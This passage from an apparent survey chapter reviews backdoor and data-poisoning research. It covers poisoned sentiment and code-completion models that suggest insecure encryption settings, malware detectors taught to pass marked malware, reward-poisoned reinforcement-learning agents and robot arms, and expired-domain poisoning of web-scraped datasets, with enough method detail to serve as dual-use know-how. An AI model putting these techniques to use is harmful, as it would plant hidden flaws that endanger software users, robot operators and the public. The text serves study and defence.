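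For their main experiment, they took RoBERTa, a language model that other researchers had pretrained on general text, and fine-tuned it on 67,439 examples labelled positive or negative. They tried three triggers: the title of a James Bond film, the name of an academic conference, and a phrase insulting an actor. For each, they took 100 negative sentences, replaced the main noun phrase with the trigger, and counted how many the model classified as positive.

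The first experiment made no attempt to hide the poisoning. When the training set included 50 negative sentences that contained the trigger phrase and were labeled "positive" (about 0.07% of the set), the attack succeeded on 100% of the test sentences for all three phrases.

The concealed version starts from what the attacker wants the trained model to do. Let $D$ be the clean data, $P$ the poisoned examples, and $A$ a set of negative sentences containing the trigger, which the attacker writes and keeps. Let $L_{\text{adv}}$ be the model's loss on $A$ when the desired answer is "positive". The attacker looks for the poison $P$ that makes

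$$L_{\text{adv}}\big(A;\ \theta^*(P)\big), \qquad \theta^*(P) = \arg\min_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\ \theta),$$

as small as possible. Solving this directly would mean training a new model for every candidate $P$. Wallace and colleagues look only one training step ahead instead:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(D \cup P;\ \theta_t).$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}$ measures how fast the loss would change with a small change in each parameter, and training moves the parameters a small distance $\eta$ in the opposite direction. Since the new parameters $\theta_{t+1}$ depend on the poison, the attacker can also compute the gradient of $L_{\text{adv}}$ with respect to the poison, which shows how changing each part of a poisoned sentence would affect the model's later answers about the film.

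With an image, the attacker would now adjust the pixels. Words can't be changed by small amounts, but the model represents each token (a word or part of a word) by a list of numbers called its embedding, and the gradient gives a direction in which to move the embedding. The search tries real tokens whose embeddings lie in roughly that direction and keeps the one that works best. It starts with a sentence that contains the trigger and replaces tokens one at a time until none of the trigger's tokens are left. Because the attacker can't see the victim's parameters, Wallace and colleagues computed the gradients on several models they had trained separately.

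This is possible because an example affects a model only by changing its parameters, and two sentences with no words in common can change them in similar ways. It is less clear why particular sentences do so. Wallace and colleagues found that similarity between the model's internal representations of the poisoned sentences and of sentences about the film is not the only reason. In the representations of a model trained without poison, many of the poisoned sentences were farther from the film sentences than ordinary training examples were.

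With 50 concealed examples, the attack succeeded on 49% of sentences containing the film title, and the rate varied between the three phrases. Concealment roughly halved the attack's success rate in this case. Accuracy on the regular validation set fell by at most 0.1 percentage points, from 94.8%.

A company that noticed something wrong with its results for the film would naturally search its training data for the title. That search would find only honest examples, if any, and deleting them might even help the attacker by removing correct evidence about the film. The wording of the poisoned examples is a weakness, because they barely read as English and some are still recognisable as complaints despite their positive labels. Wallace and colleagues used another language model to rank the training examples by how improbable their wording was. A person who checked the 622 most improbable of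 the 6,970 examples would have found only 18 of the 50 poisoned ones, because genuine film reviews can be strangely worded too. A defender who already knows the trigger can do better by comparing internal representations, but finding 42 of the 50 still meant checking 1,555 examples.

Stopping training early also helps, because the model learns the ordinary task faster than it learns the backdoor. This reduces accuracy somewhat, and a defender who is unaware of the attack cannot tell how early to stop.

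The method worked less well on models that produce text. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on about 50,000 Reddit comments and tried to make it write negative sentences about the iPhone. With 150 concealed examples, nearly 20% of its sentences about the phone were negative. Even poison that named the phone had no effect with fewer than 50 examples. They also trained a German–English translation model on 160,239 sentence pairs and tried to make it translate "iced coffee" as "hot coffee". The attack always worked with more than 30 openly poisoned pairs. With 150 concealed examples, it worked more than 40% of the time, but only after they allowed the word "coffee" in the poison. "Poisoned instruction and preference data" covers similar triggers in assistants that follow instructions.

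In all of these tests, Wallace and colleagues tried the poison on newly trained copies of the same kind of model, so the results assume that the attacker guesses the victim's architecture correctly. They thought this assumption was realistic for tasks where nearly everyone uses the same architecture.

### Code completion and insecure settings

A code-completion tool suggests how a line of code might continue as a programmer types. Its model is trained, usually on a large collection of public projects, to predict each token of a file from the tokens before it. The next token serves as the label, so nobody has to label the data separately, and anyone who writes a file in the collection controls both its inputs and its labels.

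*You Autocomplete Me* (Schuster, Song and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who poisons a code completion model so that it suggests insecure settings. The attacker can add files to a project that the model trains on, but cannot change the training process, the finished model or the code of the people who use it. Getting a project into the training data need not be hard, because developers of such models select projects by their number of stars, which are public "likes" on the code-hosting site GitHub. About 600 stars put a project among the top 5,000 in Python, and some online services claim to sell stars.

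The attacker cannot add an odd phrase to a stranger's program, so the trigger has to be something that programmers write anyway. Schuster and colleagues used the points in a program where the programmer makes a security choice, and tried to make the model suggest an insecure option at three of them. The first is the encryption mode. The insecure option, ECB, encrypts identical blocks of data identically, so someone who intercepts the message can see the repetition. The second is the version of the protocol that protects web connections, where the insecure option is SSLv3, an outdated version with known attacks. The third is the number of times a program scrambles a password to turn it into an encryption key. The recommended minimum is 1,000, and a much lower number makes passwords easier to guess.

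The researchers trained two completion models on 2,800 popular Python projects. One used GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The other was their own version of Pythia, an LSTM that reads a program's grammatical structure and that Microsoft had built into its Visual Studio editor. For most attacks, 800 of the poisoned files contained the insecure option. The other poisoned files contained different settings, so that the model would still predict those settings accurately. The poisoned files had to be grammatically correct Python, or a simple check would expose them, but they did not have to work, because nobody runs training files.

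The table gives the share of test files in which the insecure option was the model's first suggestion, before and after data poisoning. The attacker wants to affect every project in the general attack and only one project in the targeted attack.

| Model | Insecure option | General attack | Targeted attack: chosen project | Targeted attack: other projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | ECB encryption | 0.0% → 100.0% | 0.0% → 49.5% | 0.0% → 22.0% |
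| GPT-2 | SSLv3 | 2.2% → 90.5% | 3.3% → 46.3% | 3.7% → 25.0% |
| GPT-2 | Too few repetitions | 0.6% → 77.4% | 0.0% → 37.7% | 0.3% → 25.4% |
| Pythia | ECB encryption | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| Pythia | SSLv3 | 0.0% → 39.5% | 0.0% → 96.7% | 0.0% → 11.7% |

The general attack worked very well on GPT-2 and unevenly on Pythia, where ECB appeared more often among the top five suggestions but never became the first. Overall accuracy barely changed. The poisoned GPT-2 models had the right completion among their first five suggestions in 92.6% to 92.9% of cases, against 92.7% without poison. Accuracy dropped only close to the trigger, when a programmer used the same security modules for something else. In those cases, the share of first suggestions that were right fell from 41% to 29% for the connection module and from 60% to 50% for the encryption module. As with the speed-limit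 signs in the bomb-sticker experiment, someone would have to test these cases separately to see the drop.

### Aiming at one project or developer

The targeted attack works because files from the same project tend to share some text near the top, such as a copyright notice, an author's email address or a line that loads the project's own modules. For about half of the projects that Schuster and colleagues examined, three such features were enough to cover more than half of the files. The attacker writes some poisoned files in which the insecure option follows the target's features, and others in which a secure option appears without them. To fit both kinds of file, the model has to learn to associate the insecure option with the target's features.

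GPT-2 only partly learned to limit the insecure suggestion to the chosen projects. ECB became the first suggestion in 49.5% of those projects' files, but also in 22.0% of files from elsewhere. The paper's most striking examples, in which the model recommended an insecure option with almost complete confidence in one real project and almost never outside it, come from model poisoning, where the attacker fine-tunes the model directly. In larger tests of this method, ECB was the first suggestion in 73.6% of targeted files and 0.3% of others. An attacker who can only supply files therefore targets projects much less precisely, although the SSLv3 attack on Pythia shows that such targeting can sometimes work well.

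The targeted tests may also slightly overestimate the attack's success. Schuster and colleagues took the identifying features from the same files they later tested the model on, whereas a real attacker would have only an older version of the project. They argue this matters little, because such features usually appear in dozens of a project's files and would probably appear in new ones too.

### How the harm reaches other people's software

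After releasing the poisoned training data, an attacker who targets a code-completion model doesn't have to do anything else to get a weakness into other companies' software. When a programmer at one of those companies is setting an encryption mode, the model might suggest ECB, which is insecure. If the programmer accepts, the attacker, or anyone else who knows how to exploit the weakness, can use it against the product's customers. Neither the programmer nor the customers need to have heard of the project that contained the poisoned files.

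The suggestion is also unlikely to look like sabotage, because programmers often make these mistakes themselves. The unpoisoned GPT-2 model already listed ECB among its first five suggestions in every test file, and poisoning moved it to the top.

The harm still depends on a person accepting the suggestion, and the success rates in the table do not measure how often that happens. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) examines this through a survey of developers and a laboratory study. Developers who worked with a poisoned code generator were more likely to use vulnerable code, whatever their expertise in security. A coding agent that runs commands itself, like those attacked in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), may cause harm without anyone accepting a suggestion.

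### Newer coding models

Researchers have since repeated the attack on models that write whole snippets of code from a description in plain English. *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023) reports that poisoning less than about 3% of the fine-tuning data made two pretrained models, CodeBERT and CodeT5+, produce vulnerable code in roughly 12% to 41% of the attacked cases. Without poisoning, they never did. Fine-tuning sets for such models can be as small as a thousand examples, 3% of which is about thirty. The pretrained models, though better, were also more susceptible than an older kind trained from scratch.

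These attacks don't need an unusual phrase as a trigger. In *Poisoning Programs by Un-Repairing Code* (2024), for example, the attacker pairs vulnerable code with ordinary descriptions of what the code should do. A request for that kind of code is then enough to make the model produce the vulnerability. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), the poisoned files never contain the complete insecure line, and the model fills in the missing part from the programmer's own code.

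Some later experiments use far less poison than the 800 files Schuster and colleagues used. *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), which traces bad suggestions back to the training examples that caused them, tests eight attacks on code completion. Most of the attacks use 20 poisoned examples and 80,000 clean files. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) compares fixed triggers with ones whose wording varies from file to file. Without a defence, all the triggers worked every time, even at a poisoning rate of 1%. The two papers use different models and tasks, so their results don't reliably show a trend in the amount of poison.

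Access to the weights gives an attacker still more freedom. In *Poison with Style*, Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) used a programmer's coding style as the trigger. When given code in that style, their model continued it with one class of vulnerability, improper input checking, in 95% of cases. Its score on two standard programming tests fell by less than 5%. But they fine-tuned the model themselves in two stages, so the result does not show that somebody who only publishes code could do the same.

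Finding a backdoor in a model doesn't prove that anyone planted it. *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024), a review of the field, cites work showing that code models can have exploitable backdoors even after normal training. Presumably the models learn accidental patterns in their data much as they learn planted ones.

### Malware detectors and outside labels

A malware detector decides, before a program runs, whether it is harmful. Its training data is labelled, unlike a code-completion model's, but the attacker cannot choose the labels. Security companies need tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, and they get many of them from shared services where antivirus scanners label the files people submit. To get malware labelled "harmless", an attacker would have to fool the scanners.

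*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes an attacker who submits harmless programs that all carry the same pattern. Malware scanners correctly label these programs harmless, which makes the attack clean-label poisoning. A detector trained on them can learn to treat the pattern as a sign that a program is harmless. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware before releasing it.

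The detectors that Severi and colleagues studied work from a list of features that software extracts from each file, such as its size or number of sections, rather than from the raw bytes. The main dataset, EMBER, describes each Windows program by 2,351 features, and its training set has 600,000 labelled programs, half of them malicious. The team trained two detectors on it. One, a LightGBM model, combines many decision trees, each of which applies a series of tests to the features. The other, EmberNN, is a neural network.

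### Choosing the features

A pattern that a detector ignores will be hard to turn into a trigger, so the attacker first needs to know which features matter. Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions. For a single file it approximates the decision by a sum,

$$g(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{M} \phi_j x_j,$$

where $\phi_j$ measures how much feature $x_j$ contributed. A positive contribution pushes the decision towards "malware" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's contributions over many files shows how far the detector relies on it and in which direction.

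They turned this into two methods. One picks the features with the largest total influence, counting influence towards either answer, and gives each a value that is rare in the data or barely favours either answer. Few clean files then have similar values that could counteract the poison. This resembles Manoj and Blum's linear spam filter example, in which the attacker uses a direction that no clean email occupies.

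The other method copies a combination of feature values that already occurs in harmless software. It picks the feature that points most strongly towards "harmless" and a value of it that is common in harmless files. It then discards every file without that value and chooses the next feature from the files that remain. The resulting values are consistent with one another, so the poisoned files look much like the rest. Severi and colleagues tried three filters as defences. The best removed all the poison made by the first method but very little made by the second.

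Correct labels were less of an obstacle for Severi and colleagues than for Turner and colleagues, whose plain trigger on correctly labelled images hardly worked. The choice of features is probably a large part of the reason. Severi and colleagues' pattern sits in features that the detector already uses, whereas a small patch on a photograph of a bird is unrelated to birds until the training data links the two.

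### Keeping the files valid

When the attacker could set any feature and used 6,000 poisoned files (1% of the training set) with a pattern of eight features, the LightGBM detector recognised less than 3% of the marked malware that a detector trained without the poisoned files had caught. With 1,500 poisoned files, detection still fell below 50%. Accuracy on clean files changed by less than 0.1% on average. The neural network needed a longer pattern. With 1% of the training set poisoned, its detection rate fell to about 5% with 32 features and below 1% with 128.

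No real attacker can set all 2,351 features freely, because the file has to remain a working program. Most of the features come from hashing, a one-way calculation, and editing a program to produce a chosen hash value would be extremely hard. Excluding the hashed features left 35. Some of these depend on each other (for example, adding a writable section also raises the total number of sections), and after removing such conflicts, Severi and colleagues had 17 features they could edit reliably.

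Even then, the pattern did not fit every file, mostly because some were already larger than the size it required. They put 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs through their editing tool and ran the results in an isolated test environment. Every harmless program they managed to edit kept its harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the edited malware still did its damage. They estimated that an attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malicious ones.

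They also attacked detectors for PDF documents and Android apps. For Android, they changed only the file that lists the hardware and permissions an app requests, and they only added entries, since removing one might break the app.

| Files | Detector | What the attacker could edit | Poisoning rate | Marked malware still detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows programs | LightGBM | any feature (8 used) | 1% | under 3% |
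| Windows programs | LightGBM | 17 features | 1% | 56% to 83%, depending on the method |
| PDF documents | random forest | 30 features | 1.5% | 21% |
| Android apps | linear classifier | 30 features, additions only | 2% | 43% |

The attack was much less effective when limited to 17 features, though Severi and colleagues describe it as slightly less effective. LightGBM still caught more than half of the marked malware, and over 80% when the pattern copied harmless software, which was the hardest method to filter out. Doubling the poison restored the attack on LightGBM to roughly its unrestricted strength. An attacker who used a substitute model and had only a fifth of the training data lowered detection by about 11% at a poisoning rate of 1%, and by about 40% at 4%.

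Halving the detection rate might well be enough for a criminal. It is harder to judge whether an attacker could supply enough poison. If a company trains on 100 million files, poisoning 1% of them would take a million submissions. Far fewer would be enough if the number of poisoned files matters more than their share, as it seemed to in Carlini and Terzis's experiments, but Severi and colleagues did not test this by varying the size of the training set. Their attacker also has to know which features the detector uses, and a company can keep these partly secret.

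### What carried over from images

An attacker who can only supply data is in much the same position with these systems as in the face-recognition experiments. The malicious trainer from the stop-sign experiments is less plausible for malware detection because, as Severi and colleagues point out, security companies are cautious and usually train their own detectors, or at least control the software when they rent the hardware. A malicious trainer is still plausible for code completion. Schuster and colleagues note that a software company normally reviews and records every change to its code, but often keeps no such record for the file that holds a model's weights.

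The attacker's control over labels differs among these systems. In the film-review attack, as in the stop-sign experiments, the attacker changes the labels. In code completion, the labels are part of the training text, and in malware detection, someone other than the attacker assigns them.

The largest change is in who triggers the backdoor. A malware author still has to add the pattern to the malware, but other people supply the phrases in Wallace and colleagues' attack and the coding contexts in Schuster and colleagues' attack during ordinary work. These triggers therefore cannot be as rare as a secret pair of glasses. About 2% of the projects in Schuster and colleagues' training collection choose a mode for the most common type of encryption, so an ordinary test set of a few hundred projects would contain several examples. The fault is still hard to see in the overall score, which averages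 over every kind of completion.

A natural trigger does give the defender a chance to find the backdoor. Someone worried about encryption settings can give the model a few unfinished files and read its suggestions, without knowing anything about the attack. This check would probably miss a targeted backdoor unless the files came from the targeted project, and the company that trains the model may not have access to that project's code.

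## Reinforcement-learning agents and robots

A classifier's answer about one photograph has no effect on the next photograph. An agent that plays a game or controls a robot makes a long series of decisions, and each one affects the situation it faces next. Many such agents learn by reinforcement learning. At each step the agent observes a state, such as the current picture on a game screen, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that picks an action for each state. The agent learns from experience, by adjusting the policy so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely. Its aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to come,

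$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A reinforcement-learning agent produces its own training data by acting, so there is no fixed set of labelled examples to poison. But each step leaves a record of a state, an action and a reward, and an attacker may be able to alter some of these records. The attacker adds the trigger to a few observations and changes the rewards at those steps so that the target action is rewarded when the trigger is visible. The changed reward has the same function as the false label on a stop sign in an image classifier's training data.

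### Poisoned rewards in Atari games

Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues (2019), in *TrojDRL*, tested backdoor poisoning on agents trained to play six Atari games. Their trigger was a three-by-three-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. Whenever they put the patch into a training observation, they set the reward to +1 if the agent took the target action and to −1 otherwise. Both values lie within the normal range of rewards, so neither looks odd by itself.

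The attack needs the penalty as well as the bonus because the training method compares an action's return with the average return expected from the same state. If every action earned a bonus when the patch was visible, training would not favor the target action over the others.

Kiourti and colleagues considered two attackers. The stronger one runs the training for the victim and can change the agent's observations, rewards and actions. The weaker one supplies the training environment and can change only observations and rewards, so it has to wait for the agent to try the target action. Poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, was enough for these attacks. When the patch was visible, the agents took the target action 99% to 100% of the time. Kiourti and colleagues report that without the patch, the agents scored about as well as normally trained ones.

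In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play. The researchers counted how many steps in a row the patch had to stay on the screen before the agent lost a life. The average was 24 for the stronger attacker and 26 for the weaker one, against 723 for a normally trained agent shown the same patch. Without the patch, the two backdoored agents lasted an average of 660 and 621 steps and the normally trained agent 613, though all three figures varied widely from run to run. The ball takes about 20 steps to return to the paddle, so the backdoored agents tended to miss it at one of the first opportunities. A patch shown for a single step would probably do much less, because the agent could move the paddle back in time.

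### When a fixed bonus is too small

An agent weighs a reward of +1 or −1 against everything it could earn later. Suppose a delivery robot stands at a junction. If it turns left, it earns nothing immediately but reaches the loading dock, where it earns 10 and the run ends. If it turns right, it earns 1 and the run ends. With $\gamma = 0.9$, turning left is worth $0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$ and turning right is worth 1. The attacker wants the robot to turn right whenever a certain sticker is on the wall.

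| Situation at the junction | Value of turning left | Value of turning right | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sticker | 0 + 9 = 9 | 1 | left |
| Sticker, rewards changed to ±1 | −1 + 9 = 8 | 1 | left |
| Sticker, rewards changed to ±5 | −5 + 9 = 4 | 5 | right |
| Sticker, later return subtracted | −9 + 9 = 0 | 1 | right |

If the attacker changes rewards by only ±1, turning left is still the robot's best action when the sticker is present, and the attack fails. With ±5, the sticker reverses the best action, while the values without the sticker stay at 9 for turning left and 1 for the alternative. The 5 was chosen to suit this junction. If the reward at the dock were 100, the attacker would need a change of more than 45.

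Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) prove in *SleeperNets* that in some problems no fixed reward is large enough to make the agent learn the target action. Suppose that turning left takes the robot to a place where it can keep the sticker in view indefinitely and collect the bonus $c$ at every step by taking the target action. Turning right, the target action now, gains $c$. Turning left loses $c$ once and then gains $0.9c + 0.81c + \dots = 9c$, for a total of $8c$. Increasing $c$ raises both values in proportion, so turning left has the higher value however large $c$ is.

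A fixed bonus can also spoil the agent's normal behaviour. In a second example, the agent can take a short or a long route to the same goal. The long route has more steps at which the trigger might appear and add a bonus, so the agent learns to take it even when there is no trigger, which a developer might notice.

### Rewards that depend on later returns

The SleeperNets attack makes the changed reward depend on what the agent would earn afterwards. Let $V(s')$ be the return that the current policy can expect from the next state $s'$. In a triggered state, the attacker replaces the reward for action $a$ with

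$$R' = \mathbf{1}[a = a^+] - \gamma V(s'),$$

where the first term is 1 for the target action $a^+$ and 0 for any other. When the agent works out the value of an action, it adds $\gamma V(s')$ for everything that comes later, and this cancels the term that the attacker subtracted. The target action is therefore worth 1 and every other action is worth 0, however good or bad the consequences. The last row of the table shows this for the junction.

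The attacker also has to adjust the reward for the step before. With the sticker, the junction is now worth 1 to the robot instead of 9, so the robot might learn to avoid the corridor that leads there. To prevent this, the attacker adds $0.9 \times (9 - 1) = 7.2$ to the reward for entering the junction. Entering it is then worth the same with or without the sticker, so the robot's earlier decisions don't change.

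Rathbun and colleagues prove that a policy for this altered problem is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in the clean states if and only if it is optimal in the original problem. A training algorithm that finds an optimal policy must therefore learn both the backdoor and the normal task.

The proofs assume that triggered states never occur naturally, that each one corresponds to exactly one clean state, and that the attacker knows $V$ exactly. A real training algorithm may also stop short of the optimum. In practice the attacker waits until an episode (one complete run of the task) ends, then estimates $V$ for each step by adding up the discounted rewards that followed it. The attacker then alters the record of the episode before the agent learns from it. In TrojDRL, the attacker instead sets each reward during the episode,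 before knowing what will follow.

Rathbun and colleagues compared the two attacks in six simulated environments and did not let either attacker replace the agent's actions. The table gives averages over three training runs. Normal return is the agent's return without the trigger, as a percentage of an unpoisoned agent's return, capped at 100%.

| Environment | Limit on poisoned observations | Attack success, TrojDRL | Attack success, SleeperNets | Normal return, TrojDRL | Normal return, SleeperNets |
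|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 0.03% | 99.8% | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Q*bert | 0.03% | 98.4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Bitcoin trading | 0.005% | 97.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Robot car | 0.5% | 86.7% | 100% | 81.3% | 96.5% |
| Car racing | 0.5% | 73.0% | 100% | 26.6% | 97.0% |
| Motorway merging | 0.5% | 57.2% | 100% | 91.4% | 99.0% |

Fixed rewards worked nearly as well in the two Atari games but much worse in the driving tasks. When Rathbun and colleagues stopped subtracting the later return in car racing, the success rate of SleeperNets dropped from between 97% and 100% to about 23%, which further supports the theory's explanation. The comparison between attacks somewhat favors SleeperNets, though, because the table shows each attack at its best settings and the researchers tried more settings for their own.

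The subtracted return can be very large, so a developer who looks for unusual rewards might find the poison. *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes attackers who must keep their reward changes small and who also alter the agent's recorded transitions between states.

### Harm over many steps

The attack success rates above measure only how often the agent takes the target action. The consequences of that action depend on the task. In the motorway environment, the agent has to move left to make room for a joining car, and the target action is to move right. If this causes a collision, the agent cannot undo it. In the trading environment, the target action is to bet everything on a fall in the price of Bitcoin, but the agent can reverse the bet a day later.

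A video that accompanies *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) shows the more serious kind of outcome in simulation. A driving agent begins to stop for another car at a junction, but drives into the car when the trigger comes into view. In a second task, a robot waiter carries a ball on a plate slowly towards a table. The robot spins left and hits a wall when the trigger is present.

Backdoors that involve longer plans seem harder to implant. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme on backdoors, describes early successes with simple game-like tasks. The team later had mixed results with "treacherous turns", in which an agent behaves well for a time and then changes, and with several agents training together.

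Developers commonly judge an agent by its average return over many episodes, which can hide a rare disaster. If an ordinary episode earns 100 points, a triggered one ends in a crash and earns −1,000, and the trigger appears in one episode out of 10,000, the average falls only from 100 to 99.89. Normal variation is often far larger. In the robot-car environment, for example, the normal return of the SleeperNets agents had a standard deviation of about 25 percentage points. A developer who also recorded the worst episodes would be more likely to notice the crash, but only if the trigger appeared in testing.

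### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many newer robots learn by imitation instead of from rewards. A vision-language-action model takes in camera images and a plain-language instruction, and outputs movements for a robot arm. Developers train it on recorded demonstrations in which a person guides an arm through a task. Each moment of a recording pairs the camera images with the movement the person made. The movement serves as the label, so an attacker can poison the recordings much as Gu and colleagues poisoned photographs of signs.

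*BadVLA* (2025) assumes a malicious training company that knows the whole model and can change the loss function as well as the data. The company first trains the part of the model that processes images, using a loss that keeps the internal representations of ordinary images close to the originals and pushes those of images with the trigger far away. It then freezes this part and trains the rest of the model on clean demonstrations only. Because the rest of the model was never trained on the displaced representations, it responds to them with incoherent movements.

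All the tests took place in simulation. On four sets of tabletop tasks, a backdoored version of the open model OpenVLA completed 95.0% to 96.7% of tasks without the trigger and none when the trigger, a small block of pixels, appeared in the image. In the triggered attempts, the arm started in the right direction, but small errors built up until it missed the object. When the researchers fine-tuned a backdoored model for a different set of tasks, it learned them fairly well, but the published figures imply that practically every triggered attempt still failed.

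*BadVLA* also reports an attempt to plant the backdoor through data alone, by pairing the trigger with random movements. The resulting model failed every task, with or without the trigger. The random movements are a likelier cause than data poisoning itself, because two experiments in 2026 succeeded on physical robot arms using only poisoned demonstrations.

*!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) describes an attack on a small open model trained to make a robot arm put a Lego brick on a black square. Three poisoned demonstrations were added to 320 clean ones. In each, the instruction began with a trigger word and the recorded movements held the arm in one fixed position. After training, the arm failed in all 90 attempts with the trigger word and succeeded in about half of the attempts without it, as it had before poisoning. A single poisoned demonstration reduced success with the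 trigger word to 6.7%, but the poison accounts for only part of that drop, because the trigger word alone reduced the unpoisoned model's success to 27.8%.

In the second experiment, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (*Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, 2026) altered five demonstrations, a tenth of the training set, for two commercial industrial arms. The trigger was a common workshop object at the edge of the camera's view, and it was meant to make the arm drop the part it was lifting. Across two tasks and both arms, the arm dropped the part in 36 of 40 runs with the trigger and did its normal job in 37 of 40 runs without it. Industrial arms have safety systems that stop movements that are too fast or too forceful, but these don't prevent the attack because opening the gripper is a permitted movement, even at the wrong moment.

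In *State Backdoor* (2026), the trigger is the position of the robot's arm at the start of the task, rather than something the robot sees or reads. The attacker needs access only to the training data.

### Making a robot do a different task

Making a robot fail is easier than making it carry out a task the attacker chose. *AttackVLA* (2025) notes that earlier attacks on robot-control models mostly caused failures or one fixed behaviour, such as letting go of an object. To complete the attacker's task, the arm has to approach the right object, grasp it, carry it and put it down, while the camera image changes at every step. *TMT* (2026), a paper on detecting such attacks, includes a physical example in which the arm is told to put a carrot in a pot. When an eggplant, the trigger, is on the table, the arm instead picks up a knife and moves it to the middle of the workspace.

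The strongest evidence that a robot can be backdoored with little poison comes from Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack*. They poisoned 1% of the demonstrations used to train four models. The attack was meant to make the robot ignore its instruction whenever a trigger object was on the table and put that object on a plate instead. In simulation, it succeeded in 78.2% of triggered runs on average, compared with 15.5% for the best earlier attack using the same amount of poison. Success on normal tasks was 3.8 percentage points below the published results for clean models.

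The earlier attacks often failed because the arm lost control of the trigger object between lifting it and setting it down, although it almost always moved towards the object. In one set of tasks, one of these attacks, GoBA, disrupted 94.2% of the instructed tasks but completed only 35.6% of the attacker's. Counting every disrupted task as a success would greatly overstate how much control the attacker had.

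Huang and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the training procedure as well as the poisoned demonstrations. The attacker uses the model's internal workings to design the look, size and position of the trigger object, then trains separate sets of parameters on clean and poisoned examples and merges them at the end. Separating them keeps the clean examples from weakening the effect of the poisoned ones. On one model and set of tasks, the full method succeeded in 86.4% of triggered runs. The designed object still succeeded in 68.8% with ordinary mixed training, while an undesigned object succeeded in only 20.4% even with the special training. Most of the gain therefore came from the trigger's design, which requires detailed knowledge of the model.

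They also tested one model on a physical arm, with 200 clean and two poisoned demonstrations for each of four tasks. With the trigger present, the arm completed the attacker's task in 46 of 80 runs and failed its instructed task in 72. It also failed its instructed task in 32 of 80 runs without the trigger, so the trigger may not have caused all 72 failures. The 46 completed tasks are better evidence that the attack worked, because an arm is unlikely to pick up the wrong cup and set it on a particular plate by accident.

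### Who could get this access

TrojDRL and SleeperNets both require an attacker who can change the agent's observations and rewards during training. Rathbun and colleagues assume that the attacker has broken into the training machine. Someone with that much access could often tamper with the model directly, so these attacks provide little evidence of what an outsider could do. A simulator's supplier is a more plausible attacker, because developers often train agents in software that somebody else wrote. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* describes what it calls a reward-free attack from this position. An agent can also learn from a fixed record of earlier experience, to which outsiders might contribute. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists one attack that uses such a record, Baffle, which its developers tested in simulation.

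The language models behind chatbots are also trained with reinforcement learning, often using rewards based on people's preference ratings. "Poisoned instruction and preference data" covers who can tamper with those ratings.

The attacker then has to get the trigger in front of the agent. This is easier when the trigger is a physical object, such as a mug left on a table, because more people can enter the room than can insert pixels into the robot's camera feed. *When Backdoors Meet Partial Observability* (2026) reports that triggers printed on paper worked on a TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot trained by reinforcement learning.

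An outsider may be able to poison the training data of robots that learn from demonstrations by contributing to a shared collection, without breaking into any system. Bühler and Schutera cite a count of 481 datasets and about 22,900 demonstrations in the community collection of LeRobot, an open platform where hobbyists and laboratories share recordings. They calculate that poisoning 1% of the collection would take about 230 demonstrations, which an attacker could make by editing existing recordings, without owning a robot. Far fewer might be enough if success depends more on the number of poisoned demonstrations than on their share of the data, but their experiment, with one task, one model and 320 clean demonstrations, is too limited to show whether this is true.

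## How an outsider gets data into a web-scraped training set

Most backdoor experiments begin with the poison already in the training set. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) point out that hundreds of papers assume an attacker can put it there. They asked whether someone with little money and no inside knowledge could get poisoned examples into a real dataset without guessing which parts of the web its makers would collect. They found two ways, both of which work because web pages change over time.

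### Web addresses that change hands

Many image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, without the images themselves. LAION-400M, for example, is a list of about 400 million addresses with a caption for each, and anyone who wants to train on it has to download the images from those addresses. Publishers don't distribute the images because of storage costs, privacy and copyright.

Someone who downloads images from the list a year after it was compiled may receive different pictures from the ones its compilers saw. A web domain's owner has to pay a regular fee to keep it, and when the payments stop, anyone can register the name and decide what the old addresses return. The new owner can change the pictures but not their captions, which are stored in the list. Carlini and colleagues call this attack split-view poisoning.

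The researchers looked up every domain in ten datasets during 2022, counted the pictures on domains that had expired, and checked which of those domains were for sale. The table gives their results for five of the datasets.

| Dataset and year of release | Entries (millions) | Share on expired domains | Share an attacker could buy for $1,000 | Downloads per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig (2010) | 0.06 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | at least 15 |
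| Conceptual Captions (2018) | 3.3 | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | at least 29 |
| LAION-400M (2021) | 408 | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | at least 10 |
| COYO-700M (2022) | 747 | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | at least 5 |
| LAION-2B-en (2022) | 2,323 | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | at least 7 |

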